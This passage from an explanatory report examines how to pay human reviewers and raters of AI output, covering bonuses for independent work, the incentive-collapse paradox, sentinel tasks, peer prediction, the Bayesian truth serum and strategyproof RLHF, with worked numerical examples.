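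The flat bonus also reduced acceptance mostly on images where people should have relied on the AI. Acceptance fell by 44 percentage points where the AI did better than people, but by only 7 points where people did better. An employer who measured overreliance by counting accepted answers would have wrongly concluded that the flat bonus worked very well.

Accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. The researchers report these differences as statistically significant, but their test appears to count the weights as extra participants. Judging by the paper's effect sizes, a difference of up to about 4 points could easily arise by chance with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus looked most useful on images where people usually did better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. That gain is promising, but it could also be due to chance.

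People who received the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. Multiplying their number of images by their accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the flat one. If an employer pays by the task, raters who take this extra care will earn less unless the rate rises.

### Claiming credit for independent work

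The flat bonus gave people a reason to choose the work-alone option and then enter the AI's answer from memory. Holstein and colleagues count 45.4% of the flat-bonus group's answers as gaming, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. But they include every work-alone answer that matched the AI's, even if the person reached it honestly, so 45.4% is an upper limit on copying. People who work alone more often will also have more of these honest matches.

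Some gaming certainly occurred, since one participant admitted to choosing the work-alone option for the bonus even when the AI was right. The flat-bonus group's speed also suggests gaming. The researchers had assumed when designing the bonus that solving an image takes about 20 seconds, which would allow 15 images in five minutes, but this group completed nearly 27 while rarely accepting the AI's answer openly. Secretly copying the AI's answers would also explain why the group's accuracy stayed high on images where the AI did better.

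If a reviewer has already seen the AI's answer, an employer can't tell honest agreement from copying. A bonus for independent work is therefore safer when the system hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Sentinel tasks, which have known correct answers, can also help, because a reviewer who claims to work alone but repeatedly gives the AI's wrong answers is probably copying.

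Targeting the bonus gives reviewers fewer chances to game it. But the bonus, like routing, depends on the AI's confidence, so it gives reviewers no extra reason to look for errors the AI makes confidently.

### When bonuses improve quality

Earlier experiments with bonuses for online workers gave conflicting results. Ho, Suri and colleagues tried to explain why in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling errors. Some were offered another dollar if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Those people found 1.3 more errors on average than people who weren't offered a bonus.

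People who received the extra dollar unconditionally improved by the same amount. The researchers think workers on this platform try harder when more money is at risk because they always fear that an employer will refuse to pay for poor work. People guaranteed their basic pay for finding a single error found 1.5 fewer errors than those without that guarantee, which supports this explanation. The conditional bonus was still cheaper because only those who met the target received it.

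Fear of rejection can therefore improve work, which complicates the workers' complaints about suspensions. But proofreaders know what a spelling error is and can find more by reading again. The threat of rejection is less useful when raters can't tell what the employer considers a good answer.

The size of the bonus also matters. Ho and colleagues point to a study that offered a 3-cent bonus on top of 30 cents and found little effect. Another found no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents on a base payment of 1 cent, perhaps because even the smallest was enough to get people's full effort. In another experiment, students did worse on intelligence-test questions when offered a very small bonus than when offered none.

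Even a large bonus won't help if more effort doesn't produce better answers. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks and found that people who spent longer did better only on the tasks where bonuses worked. Before offering a bonus, an employer can run a pilot to check whether people who spend longer do better, although slower workers may also differ in other ways. A bonus for more research probably wouldn't have helped much with the freelancers whose online research failed to improve on GPT-4's answers.

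Clearer instructions may be a better investment than bonuses. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly gave 307 people specific rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard for labelling images. Some people in each group could also earn a £3 bonus for high accuracy, on top of £4.50 in basic pay. Specific rules raised accuracy by 14% compared with the vague standard, while the bonus raised it by 3%. People who had specific rules and were offered the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%.

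That group also took the longest, at 3.4 seconds per image, 32% more than people with the vague standard and no bonus. Rating a chatbot's answer takes far longer than labelling an image, but if an employer adds detail to a rating rule without extending the timer, raters may still have to choose between following the rule and getting paid for all their time.

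## Paying for careful checking when the AI is rarely wrong

A bonus for accuracy becomes less effective as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread collects 99% of the bonuses. Checking carefully can add only the other 1%, so the bonus has to be very large to make it worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may therefore rationally give up on oversight even when people and AI would do the best work together.

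*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends this result to a wider range of payment schemes. As a remedy, it proposes paying reviewers for solving sentinel tasks, where the employer knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong.

### How the price of effort rises

In their theory, the AI's answer is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0, which means submitting the AI's answer unread, and 1. If the AI is wrong, the reviewer detects and corrects the error with probability *q*(*e*), which rises with effort, though each increase in effort adds no more than the last. Effort costs the reviewer *c*(*e*), and this cost climbs faster as effort increases. The submitted answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so

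accuracy = 1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)).

Suppose the employer pays *R* for each correct answer. A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*), where *q*′(*e*) is the rate at which detection improves. A reviewer who cares only about money will increase effort until this gain equals the extra cost, *c*′(*e*). In the simple case where *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, the gain is *Rp* and the extra cost is *e*, so

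*e* = *Rp*.

To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors, the employer has to set *R* at 5 when *p* is 0.1 and at 50 when *p* is 0.01:

| AI's error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay per task with effort 0.5 | Expected pay per task for approving everything | Errors caught per 1,000 tasks | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 50 | 95 |
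| **1%** | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| **0.1%** | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per task in every row. Almost all the money goes to answers the AI got right on its own.

Yin and colleagues prove two general versions of this result, both for a reviewer who values each unit of money equally. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected pay needed to keep effort above a given level is at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on the effort level. Under any accuracy-based scheme in which another correct answer never lowers the reviewer's pay, the expected pay must be at least *C* × log(1/*p*). This second limit rises much more slowly, only doubling when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but it still grows without bound as *p* approaches zero.

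Random spot checks don't avoid the problem, because the AI is usually right on the tasks the employer checks. With an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who approves everything will pass 99% of spot checks. If the employer checks and pays for only one task in ten, it has to offer 500 per correct answer instead of 50, and its expected wage bill stays the same.

Paying reviewers to agree with one another can be worse. Suppose a colleague catches half of the AI's errors and otherwise submits the AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, a reviewer has a 50% chance of matching the colleague whether they correct the AI or copy it, so catching the error earns nothing extra. If the colleague catches 75% of errors, correcting the AI raises the chance of a match, but the bonus has to be twice as large as one for being right to give the same incentive. If every colleague copies the AI, only a reviewer who corrects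 a mistake loses the bonus.

The proof of the second theorem, however, requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate, whereas an employer who knows the error rate can design a rule for it. Suppose the error rate *p* is 0.01 and the employer pays 82 for each batch of 100 tasks with no errors. In the simple case above, the reviewer's best choice is again an effort of about 0.5, which gives a 61% chance of winning the bonus. The expected cost is 0.5 per task instead of 49.75. With an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of 824 for a perfect batch of 1,000 would also cost 0.5 per task. Pay per task has to grow without limit as errors become rarer if the batch size is fixed, but not if the batch grows as well.

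Under this scheme, the employer must find out whether a batch contains any error, and an employer who can do that cheaply hardly needs the reviewer. The scheme might suit work where mistakes show up later, such as code that fails in use. Even then, a careful reviewer would lose the whole bonus on about four batches in ten.

### Paying for planted errors

Sentinel tasks make the reward for checking independent of the AI's error rate. The employer turns a share *ρ* of tasks into sentinels and pays a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer solves. A reviewer who can't tell which tasks are sentinels has to choose the same effort for all of them. The expected bonus per task is *ρ* × *b* × *q*(*e*), and for a reviewer who values money linearly, the best effort satisfies

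*ρ* × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

The reviewer's effort does not depend on the AI's error rate *p*. In the simple case, effort is *ρb*, the share of tasks that are sentinels times the bonus. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The reviewer solves half of the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, whether the AI is wrong once in ten tasks or once in a million. The employer could get the same effort at the same expected cost with 1% sentinels and a bonus of 50, but the reviewer's income would vary more and the employer would learn less about the catch rate.

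Bonuses come on top of the fixed pay for each task. Yin and colleagues work out how an employer should divide spending between the two to estimate an average from the reviewed answers as precisely as possible. In the simple case where the share of sentinels is fixed, the employer should spend as much on expected bonuses as on fixed pay.

They tested the scheme on two existing datasets, estimating how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election and measuring an association between two properties of proteins. Compared with other ways of choosing and paying for labels, the sentinel scheme reached the same precision with about 80% less money in the survey and 70% less in the protein study. But the reviewers were simulated and followed the theory's assumptions about effort. The scheme still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when the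 simulated reviewers responded to bonuses only 25–75% as strongly as the employer expected. The savings depend on people behaving roughly as the theory assumes, and nobody has tested that by paying real reviewers this way.

The theory also leaves out false alarms. Its reviewers either correct an error or submit the AI's answer, but many real reviewers only approve or reject. Someone who rejected everything would "solve" every sentinel and earn 0.5 per task for no effort, twice as much as an honest reviewer. The employer can prevent this by paying only reviewers who identify or correct the fault. It can also plant an equal number of answers known to be right and deduct 10 from the reviewer's bonuses for each one rejected, so that rejecting everything earns nothing on average.

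### Sentinels that reviewers can recognise

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of sentinels. An employer can alter the AI's correct answers, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce errors that look artificial. It can also reuse real AI mistakes that somebody later corrected, which look authentic but are expensive to collect when the AI is good. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding 50 real mistakes means thoroughly checking about 50,000 answers. Finding sentinels therefore uses up some of the money that sentinel pay saves on wages, although many reviewers can share the same collection.

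Recognisable sentinels reduce effort on other tasks and can make checking look better than it is. Suppose that half of the sentinels in the example are obvious and reviewers solve all of these. Only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks are sentinels, so effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The employer will see reviewers solving 63% of sentinels and may think that checking has improved, although reviewers catch only 26% of the AI's real errors. If reviewers can recognise every sentinel, they have no financial reason to check anything else.

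Airports have used a similar system for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects pre-recorded images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and employers use the results to identify screeners who miss too much. The researchers warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

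Planted targets can improve detection even without a bonus, but mainly for the kinds of target that are planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for a target that was usually absent. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and adding planted ones reduced this effect. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%. The students received course credit regardless of how many they found, so money can't explain the improvement.

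In another experiment, Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing an AI's answer, but if an employer's sentinels all contain wrong facts, reviewers may get no better at noticing missing warnings.

### Whether reviewers know how many errors to expect

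Reviewers base their effort on the share of tasks they believe are sentinels, and the theory assumes that the employer announces the true share. In the example, a reviewer who thinks the share is 4% when it is really 5% will choose an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Keeping the share secret saves nothing if reviewers guess too low. An employer who overstates the share may get more effort for a while, but reviewers will notice that bonuses are rarer than promised.

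Planting many errors also changes how readily people report them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a contest in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. A third of the images were scored against known answers to decide who won prizes. In the unscored images, the share of cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the share in the scored images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unscored images but raised more false alarms.

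That may be worthwhile for rare and serious errors. But in the example with 5% sentinels and an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, about 6% of the suggestions reviewers see are wrong. Reviewers who adjust to this rate will be more suspicious of the AI than its real record justifies, and someone has to handle the extra suggestions they reject.

### Fines, liability, pride and dismissal

Both collapse theorems assume that pay can't be negative. Without that limit, the employer could pay a small fee for every task and impose a large fine for each error the reviewer misses. With an error rate of 1%, a fine of 50 gives the reviewer the same reason to check as a reward of 50 for each error caught. A reviewer whose effort is 0.5 will pay an average of 0.25 in fines per task, so a fee of 0.375 covers both the fines and the effort. The employer's net cost is 0.125 per task. At an error rate of 0.1%,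 the fine rises to 500 but the net cost stays the same.

Few contract raters could accept such large fines for missed errors. At an error rate of 1%, the fine for one missed error would equal their fees for 133 tasks, and careful reviewers would still miss half of the errors. If only one missed error in ten were discovered, the fine would have to be ten times larger. Even a reviewer with savings would probably want extra pay for the risk.

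Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study what firms might do when they can't impose fines. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Workers then have more to gain by settling for passable work, and firms have to pay more to prevent it. They predict that some firms will replace well-paid jobs that demand care with badly paid jobs that don't, even when the careful jobs would create more value in total. The prediction is theoretical, but it suggests that an employer might react to the collapse by lowering both standards and pay.

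Legal liability works like a fine, and it could be large enough to motivate a doctor or an engineer. But even reviewers who bear the full cost of missed errors will check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of missing an error. Suppose an error, if there is one, takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, while missing it costs ten hours. The reviewer should check for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, for less than a minute if it is wrong 1% of the time, and not at all below 0.85%.

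Stopping at that point is sensible if a missed error wastes only ten hours in total. If it wastes 1,000 hours across society and the reviewer is liable for only ten, the reviewer will stop checking while the AI's error rate is still about a hundred times too high. Reviewers who think the AI is better than it is will also stop too soon. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the correct rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

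Professional pride can sustain effort, depending on what reviewers take pride in. If a reviewer enjoys catching errors, each catch acts as a bonus, but catches become rarer as the AI improves. A reviewer who takes pride in reading every answer properly gets that satisfaction even when there are no errors. In the simple case, if this satisfaction is worth 0.3 per unit of effort, effort becomes 0.3 + *Rp* and never falls below 0.3. Many raters earn a flat rate and would make no effort if they cared only about money, so those who do check must have another motive. Employers can damage this motive by setting time limits too short for proper work.

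The threat of dismissal may also motivate reviewers, but only if the job is better than their alternatives, so the employer may still have to pay above the going rate. The employer also needs evidence of carelessness, and ordinary work provides little of it when the AI is rarely wrong. Over 1,000 tasks with an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who approves everything will let through one error on average, and one who catches half of all errors will let through 0.5. That difference is too small to tell the two reviewers apart. With 50 sentinels among the tasks, the first would catch none and the second about 25. Sentinels therefore let the employer enforce a standard for keeping the job, even without paying a bonus for catching them.

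### Evidence from people at work

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, provides the clearest evidence that better AI can reduce human effort. In it, 181 professional recruiters each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose real test results Dell'Acqua knew. The recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some had help from an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew how accurate their AI was.

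Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that difference.

The simple case can produce the same pattern. If *R* is 4, a reviewer whose AI is wrong 25% of the time will choose an effort of 1 and catch every error. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, effort falls to 0.6 and overall accuracy to 94%. But a worse AI isn't always better. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, overall accuracy would rise to 99%, although the reviewer would catch just 4% of its errors. In the experiment, too, recruiters whose AI was always right did best.

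In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity*, accuracy bonuses didn't significantly raise raters' overall accuracy or reduce their overreliance on the AI, though they appeared to help on harder examples. The bonuses may have been too weak an incentive, or the raters may not have been able to do better.

These experiments support the claim that people check less when the AI is better, as does the finding that fact-checkers spent less time on statements about which the AI was confident. The experiments don't test the claim about cost. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive but did not vary the bonus. An experiment on the pay needed for careful checking would have to vary both the AI's error rate and the bonus, and include error rates of 1% or less, where the theory predicts that pay rises most steeply.

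### When checking is no longer worth the price

Sentinel pay stops the cost of effort from rising as errors become rarer, but each real error caught still costs more. In the example with 5% sentinels, 1,000 tasks cost 250 in bonuses. If the AI is wrong on 1% of the ordinary tasks, the reviewer will catch about 4.75 real errors, at a cost of 53 each. At an error rate of 0.1%, the cost is about 530 each, before counting fixed pay and the cost of making the sentinels. The employer has to compare this cost with the harm an error would do.

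The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says that organisations might rationally avoid paying for constant vigilance by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last option is hard to justify if the extra errors reach users whenever reviewers' attention slips. Planting errors for reviewers to find can also keep them alert without making the AI worse.

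A more promising suggestion in the same article is to use AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of all tasks, but every error falls within a recognisable tenth of them, such as questions about recent events. Within that tenth, the error rate is 10%, so a reward of 5 per correct answer is enough for an effort of 0.5. The employer can leave the other tasks unchecked and still catch half of all the errors. The accuracy pay averages about 0.48 per task across all tasks, compared with 49.75 if the errors could be anywhere.

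## Getting honest opinions where no answer is known to be right

Sentinel tasks work only if the employer can plant an answer it knows is wrong. On questions of tone, taste or contested values, there may be no such answer. If one rater finds a chatbot's condolence message warm and another finds it patronising, neither has made a mistake, so the employer can't pay for accuracy. If it pays everyone the same, a rater who clicks at random earns as much as one who reads the message and gives an honest opinion.

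Researchers have therefore proposed paying raters according to how their answers compare with other raters' answers. These schemes are designed for raters who care only about money and effort, not for those who want to influence the model, for instance to make it share their politics.

### Paying raters to match each other

The simplest scheme, *output agreement*, pays two raters if they give the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same image and scored when their labels matched. The game is easy to explain, but it rewards players for guessing what their partner will say. If a player recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that their partner will, the player does better by answering "lynx".

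Ratings have the same problem. Suppose half of a chatbot's condolence messages are good, and 85% of raters find these warm. The other half are weaker, and only 45% find them warm. The remaining raters find the messages patronising. A rater who finds a message patronising should conclude that it is probably one of the weaker ones, but there is still a 54% chance that another rater finds it warm. If the employer pays raters when their answers match, this rater is more likely to be paid for saying "warm". Once all raters reason this way, every message is rated warm and the developer can't tell which ones are good.

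### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed a remedy called *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which is also the source of the probabilities in this example. The employer uses one rater's answer to forecast another's, then pays the first rater according to how good the forecast was. If the first rater says "warm", the employer forecasts a 71% chance that the second will too. If the first says "patronising", the forecast chance of the second saying "warm" is 54%.

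The employer can score the forecast with a formula known as the quadratic rule:

score = 2 × probability given to the second rater's actual answer − sum of the squared probabilities of both answers.

Under this rule, a forecaster expects the highest score from a forecast that matches their real beliefs. At 100 cents per point, with one cent added to avoid negative payments, the first rater earns:

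| | Second rater says "warm" | Second rater says "patronising" |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater says "warm"** | 84 cents | 0 cents |
| **First rater says "patronising"** | 58 cents | 44 cents |

A rater who finds the message patronising, and trusts the other to be honest, expects 0.54 × 58 + 0.46 × 44, or about 51 cents, for saying so. Saying "warm" would pay only 0.54 × 84, or 45 cents. A rater who finds the message warm expects 60 cents for an honest answer and 54 for a false one. The employer scores the second rater in the same way, so neither can gain by lying while the other is honest. Economists call this an equilibrium. The raters don't have to do the arithmetic, but they must trust the employer to do it correctly.

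Miller and colleagues prove that the employer can also make reading worthwhile by multiplying all the payments. This can be expensive, because one rater's opinion is such weak evidence of another's. In the example, honest raters average 57 cents, while someone who says "warm" without reading gets 55. If reading takes a minute and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, the employer has to multiply the payments by about 11, which raises average pay to more than $6 per rating. The employer could scale the payments less by starting with 35 cents for agreeing on "warm", 65 cents for agreeing on "patronising" and nothing otherwise, but average pay would still be about $1.67 for 25 cents' worth of work.

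### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction also requires the employer to know in advance how often raters like each kind of message. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking each rater two questions: what they think, and what share of other raters will give each answer. The opinion then earns

score = ln(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share),

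where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. An opinion therefore pays well if it is more common than people expected, even if most raters disagree with it.

Suppose a large group rates one of the weaker messages, and 55% find it patronising. If their predictions follow the example, the average predicted share is about 37.5%. "Patronising" then scores ln(0.55 / 0.375) = 0.38, while "warm" scores about −0.30.

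Raters don't know the result when they answer, but their own reaction is a clue to it. Someone who finds the message patronising expects 46% of others to agree, while someone who finds it warm expects only 29% to find it patronising. Each rater thinks their own opinion is more common than the other side does, so each expects it to be more common than the group predicts. Across both kinds of message, a rater who finds one patronising expects a score of 0.15 for saying so and −0.19 for saying "warm", so the honest answer is better even though this rater expects to be in the minority.

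The original method needs many raters per item because it compares raters' predictions of how others will answer with the actual share who gave each answer. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three raters.

### Agreeing without reading

Honest reporting is one of several equilibria. In the peer prediction table, if the second rater always says "warm", the first earns 84 cents for saying "warm" and 58 for saying "patronising". Two raters who always say "warm" therefore have no reason to stop, and each earns 84 cents per item instead of the 57 they would average by being honest. Always saying "patronising" is also an equilibrium, though it pays only 44 cents. The truth serum has similar equilibria.

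Designers can't remove every uninformative equilibrium, because the payments depend only on what raters say, but they can make some of these equilibria less profitable. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to adjust peer prediction for questions with two possible answers so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium.

Under another approach, the employer pays raters for how often their answers to the same message match, minus how often their answers to different messages match. Two raters who always say "warm" match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Honest raters in the example match 62.5% of the time on the same message and 54.5% of the time on different messages, so they earn a little. But they would earn just as much if they all reported the opposite of what they thought, and Lehmann notes that even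 the most elaborate schemes have this problem.

### Tests with real people

Real people find the uninformative equilibria. For *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited nearly 2,000 online workers to play a game in which each player privately received one of two kinds of candy and reported which it was. Players in the main treatments earned money according to how their reports compared with those of two or three others. In one version, they could expect 91 cents a round if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone always claimed to have M&M's. By the last of 20 rounds, all three players were always claiming M&M's in about 46% of games, while everyone was honest in only about 5%.

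The researchers then tried payment rules that removed the simplest uninformative equilibria or made them pay badly. Players stopped coordinating on a single answer, but no game ended with everyone honest. In a final version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds told the truth throughout.

Honesty was easy in the game because players only had to report a candy they had already seen. A flat rate would probably do worse if forming an opinion took effort. Players also had the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds and saw summaries of their past reports, which helped them coordinate. An employer could make coordination harder by changing each rater's partners and hiding their answers. Even so, Gao and colleagues show that a clever payment rule can make people less honest than having no rule.

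Other trials are more encouraging. Lehmann reviews one in which people could do extra unpaid tasks to gather evidence before answering. They did more of these when their pay depended on other people's answers than when it was flat, but fewer than when it depended on the truth. Variants of peer prediction also slightly improved grading by students in a real class and self-reports by online workers, though it is unclear how well participants understood the payments.

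Tests of the truth serum have mostly measured the effect of telling people that honesty will earn them the most, because experimenters usually say this without explaining the scoring. In one such study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the donation was real. Those who were asked the hypothetical question and told that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%. The statement can clearly work, but Lehmann points out that it may be false, because honesty earns the most only if the method's assumptions hold and other people are honest too. Raters who discovered that it was false might stop trusting their employer.

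In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes calculated what several schemes would have paid for three million assessments that students on the edX platform gave one another. Such simulations on existing ratings are useful for comparing how much payments vary and how strongly they reward effort, but they can't show how people would have rated if they had known about the payments. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these schemes yet.

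### Raters who want to influence the model

A rater with a political goal may be willing to lose money for it. In the peer prediction table, calling a patronising message "warm" costs the rater about 6 cents on average, which is little to someone who cares about what the model learns. If like-minded raters do the same, the rater may even earn more by lying.

When a developer averages raters' opinions, raters who want the result to match their own view have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters say how critical a model should be of a proposed tax, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average is 50. If the last rater says 100 instead of 70, the average rises to 56, which is closer to what that rater wants. Others can respond by exaggerating in the opposite direction. If the developer uses the median, which is the middle answer, the result is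 50 whether the last rater says 70 or 100. That rater could change the median only by answering below 50, which would move it further from 70.

RLHF collects comparisons rather than scores, but raters can still choose as if they held more extreme views. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters. In political terms, each cares only about how well an answer covers their own side's arguments:

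| | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced answer** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **One-sided answer** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a developer that maximises the total will train the model to give the balanced answer. But rater 1 can judge comparisons as if the other side's arguments were harmful. This cuts the balanced answer's apparent total to 0.5, so the model learns the one-sided answer. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. In an extreme case the researchers construct, a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the whole group.

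### The price of making exaggeration useless

A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a better model by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total value, where *k* is the number of raters.

The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. With three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or limit the choice to two fixed outcomes. Rules that use chance can only mix these two types. Suppose there are ten raters and the method always picks rater 1's favourite answer, which is worth 1 to rater 1 and almost nothing to the other nine. If another answer is worth nearly 1 to all ten, the group gets a total of about 1 when it could have had nearly 10. This is a worst case, and the loss will be small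 when raters want similar things.

The researchers get around this limit by assuming that a model's features can vary independently, so that making answers more detailed, for example, never requires making them less polite. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under a cautious reading of those estimates. Raters can still gain a little by exploiting errors in the estimates, but the guaranteed maximum gain halves when each rater provides four times as many comparisons.

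The guarantee on the model's quality requires much more data. The possible loss from estimation errors is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of comparisons each one provides. To double the number of raters without weakening this part of the guarantee, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose six of ten raters slightly dislike a feature and value it at −1, while the other four want it badly and value it at 5. The total is +14, but the median is −1, so the method avoids the feature. Adding more raters with the same mix of views would not help. Kleine Buening and colleagues say their method approaches the best possible model as raters and data increase, but their proof assumes that the median approaches the average, which it does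 not when preferences are lopsided like these. They also assume that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and report no experiments.

Payments make it possible to keep the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several schemes for combining people's preferences or reward models, often based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, an auction method that charges participants for the harm their reports do to others. In the political example, rater 1 would pay 0.5 for switching the model to the one-sided answer, because rater 2 would lose that much. The switch is worth only 0.25 to rater 1, so rater 1 does better by reporting honestly, and the model stays balanced.

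This protects the total value without assuming independent features, but it requires people to put a monetary value on the model's behaviour and pay for their influence. That might suit companies that share a model, and one of the cited schemes is for online advertising, but it is a poor fit for contract raters. Even if an employer deducted the charges from a fixed fee, raters who can afford to lose the fee would have more say over the model's politics than those who need it. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

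### What the payments assume about raters

Most schemes that pay for honesty assume that raters start with the same beliefs and that those who react the same way draw the same conclusions. Lehmann thinks this can hold when people only report what they see, as in labelling data, but not when they make more complex judgements. The data collected for the truth serum can be used to check whether raters share beliefs, but he found no study that reported doing so. One study of energy forecasts produced scores that make no sense if the assumptions hold. Experts who predicted a price rise of 11–25% or of more than 50% earned high scores, while those who predicted 26–50% earned negative ones.

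The assumption is especially doubtful for matters of taste. A rater who knows they find messages patronising more often than other people do may dislike a message and still expect 70% of others to find it warm. Under the peer prediction table, they would earn about 59 cents for saying "warm" and 54 cents for answering honestly, so the scheme pays them to hide a minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some raters have no settled opinion, so no payment could get them to reveal one.

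The usual guarantees also assume that raters care only about their average score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that honesty may not be the best choice if raters care about something else. Suppose the employer in the example uses the scores to award a prize to anyone who earns at least 60 cents on an item. A rater who finds the message patronising can then win only by saying "warm". Many experiments have paid prizes only to the top scorers, which can distort incentives in the same way. Zhang and colleagues propose a scheme for questions with two answers in which honest raters have at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as they would by lying.

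There is little sign that AI developers pay raters in any of these ways. Lehmann lists applications including surveys on research misconduct and crime, but no developer's rating programme. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to the models themselves, rewarding honest and informative answers when strong supervision is unavailable. They describe this body of work as underused in research on language models. Developers may use such payments without publishing the details. A developer could test them by randomly assigning raters to either the new scheme or a flat rate, then comparing the two groups' accuracy on questions with known answers.

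## Deciding how much judgement should adjust a metric

Most employers have an imperfect measure of their workers' performance and a manager who can see some of what it misses. A developer training or testing a chatbot is in a similar position. An *objective metric* is a measure computed by a fixed rule, such as the number of faults a tester reports or a chatbot's share of thumbs-up votes. A *subjective adjustment* is a change that a person makes, using their judgement, to a metric's value, weight or consequence. Metrics can reward the wrong behaviour, but managers can have favourites or break promises, so the employer has to decide how much to rely on each.

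### The best weight on a distorted metric

Until 1992, the retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) work out how strongly an employer should reward performance on a metric with this kind of flaw.

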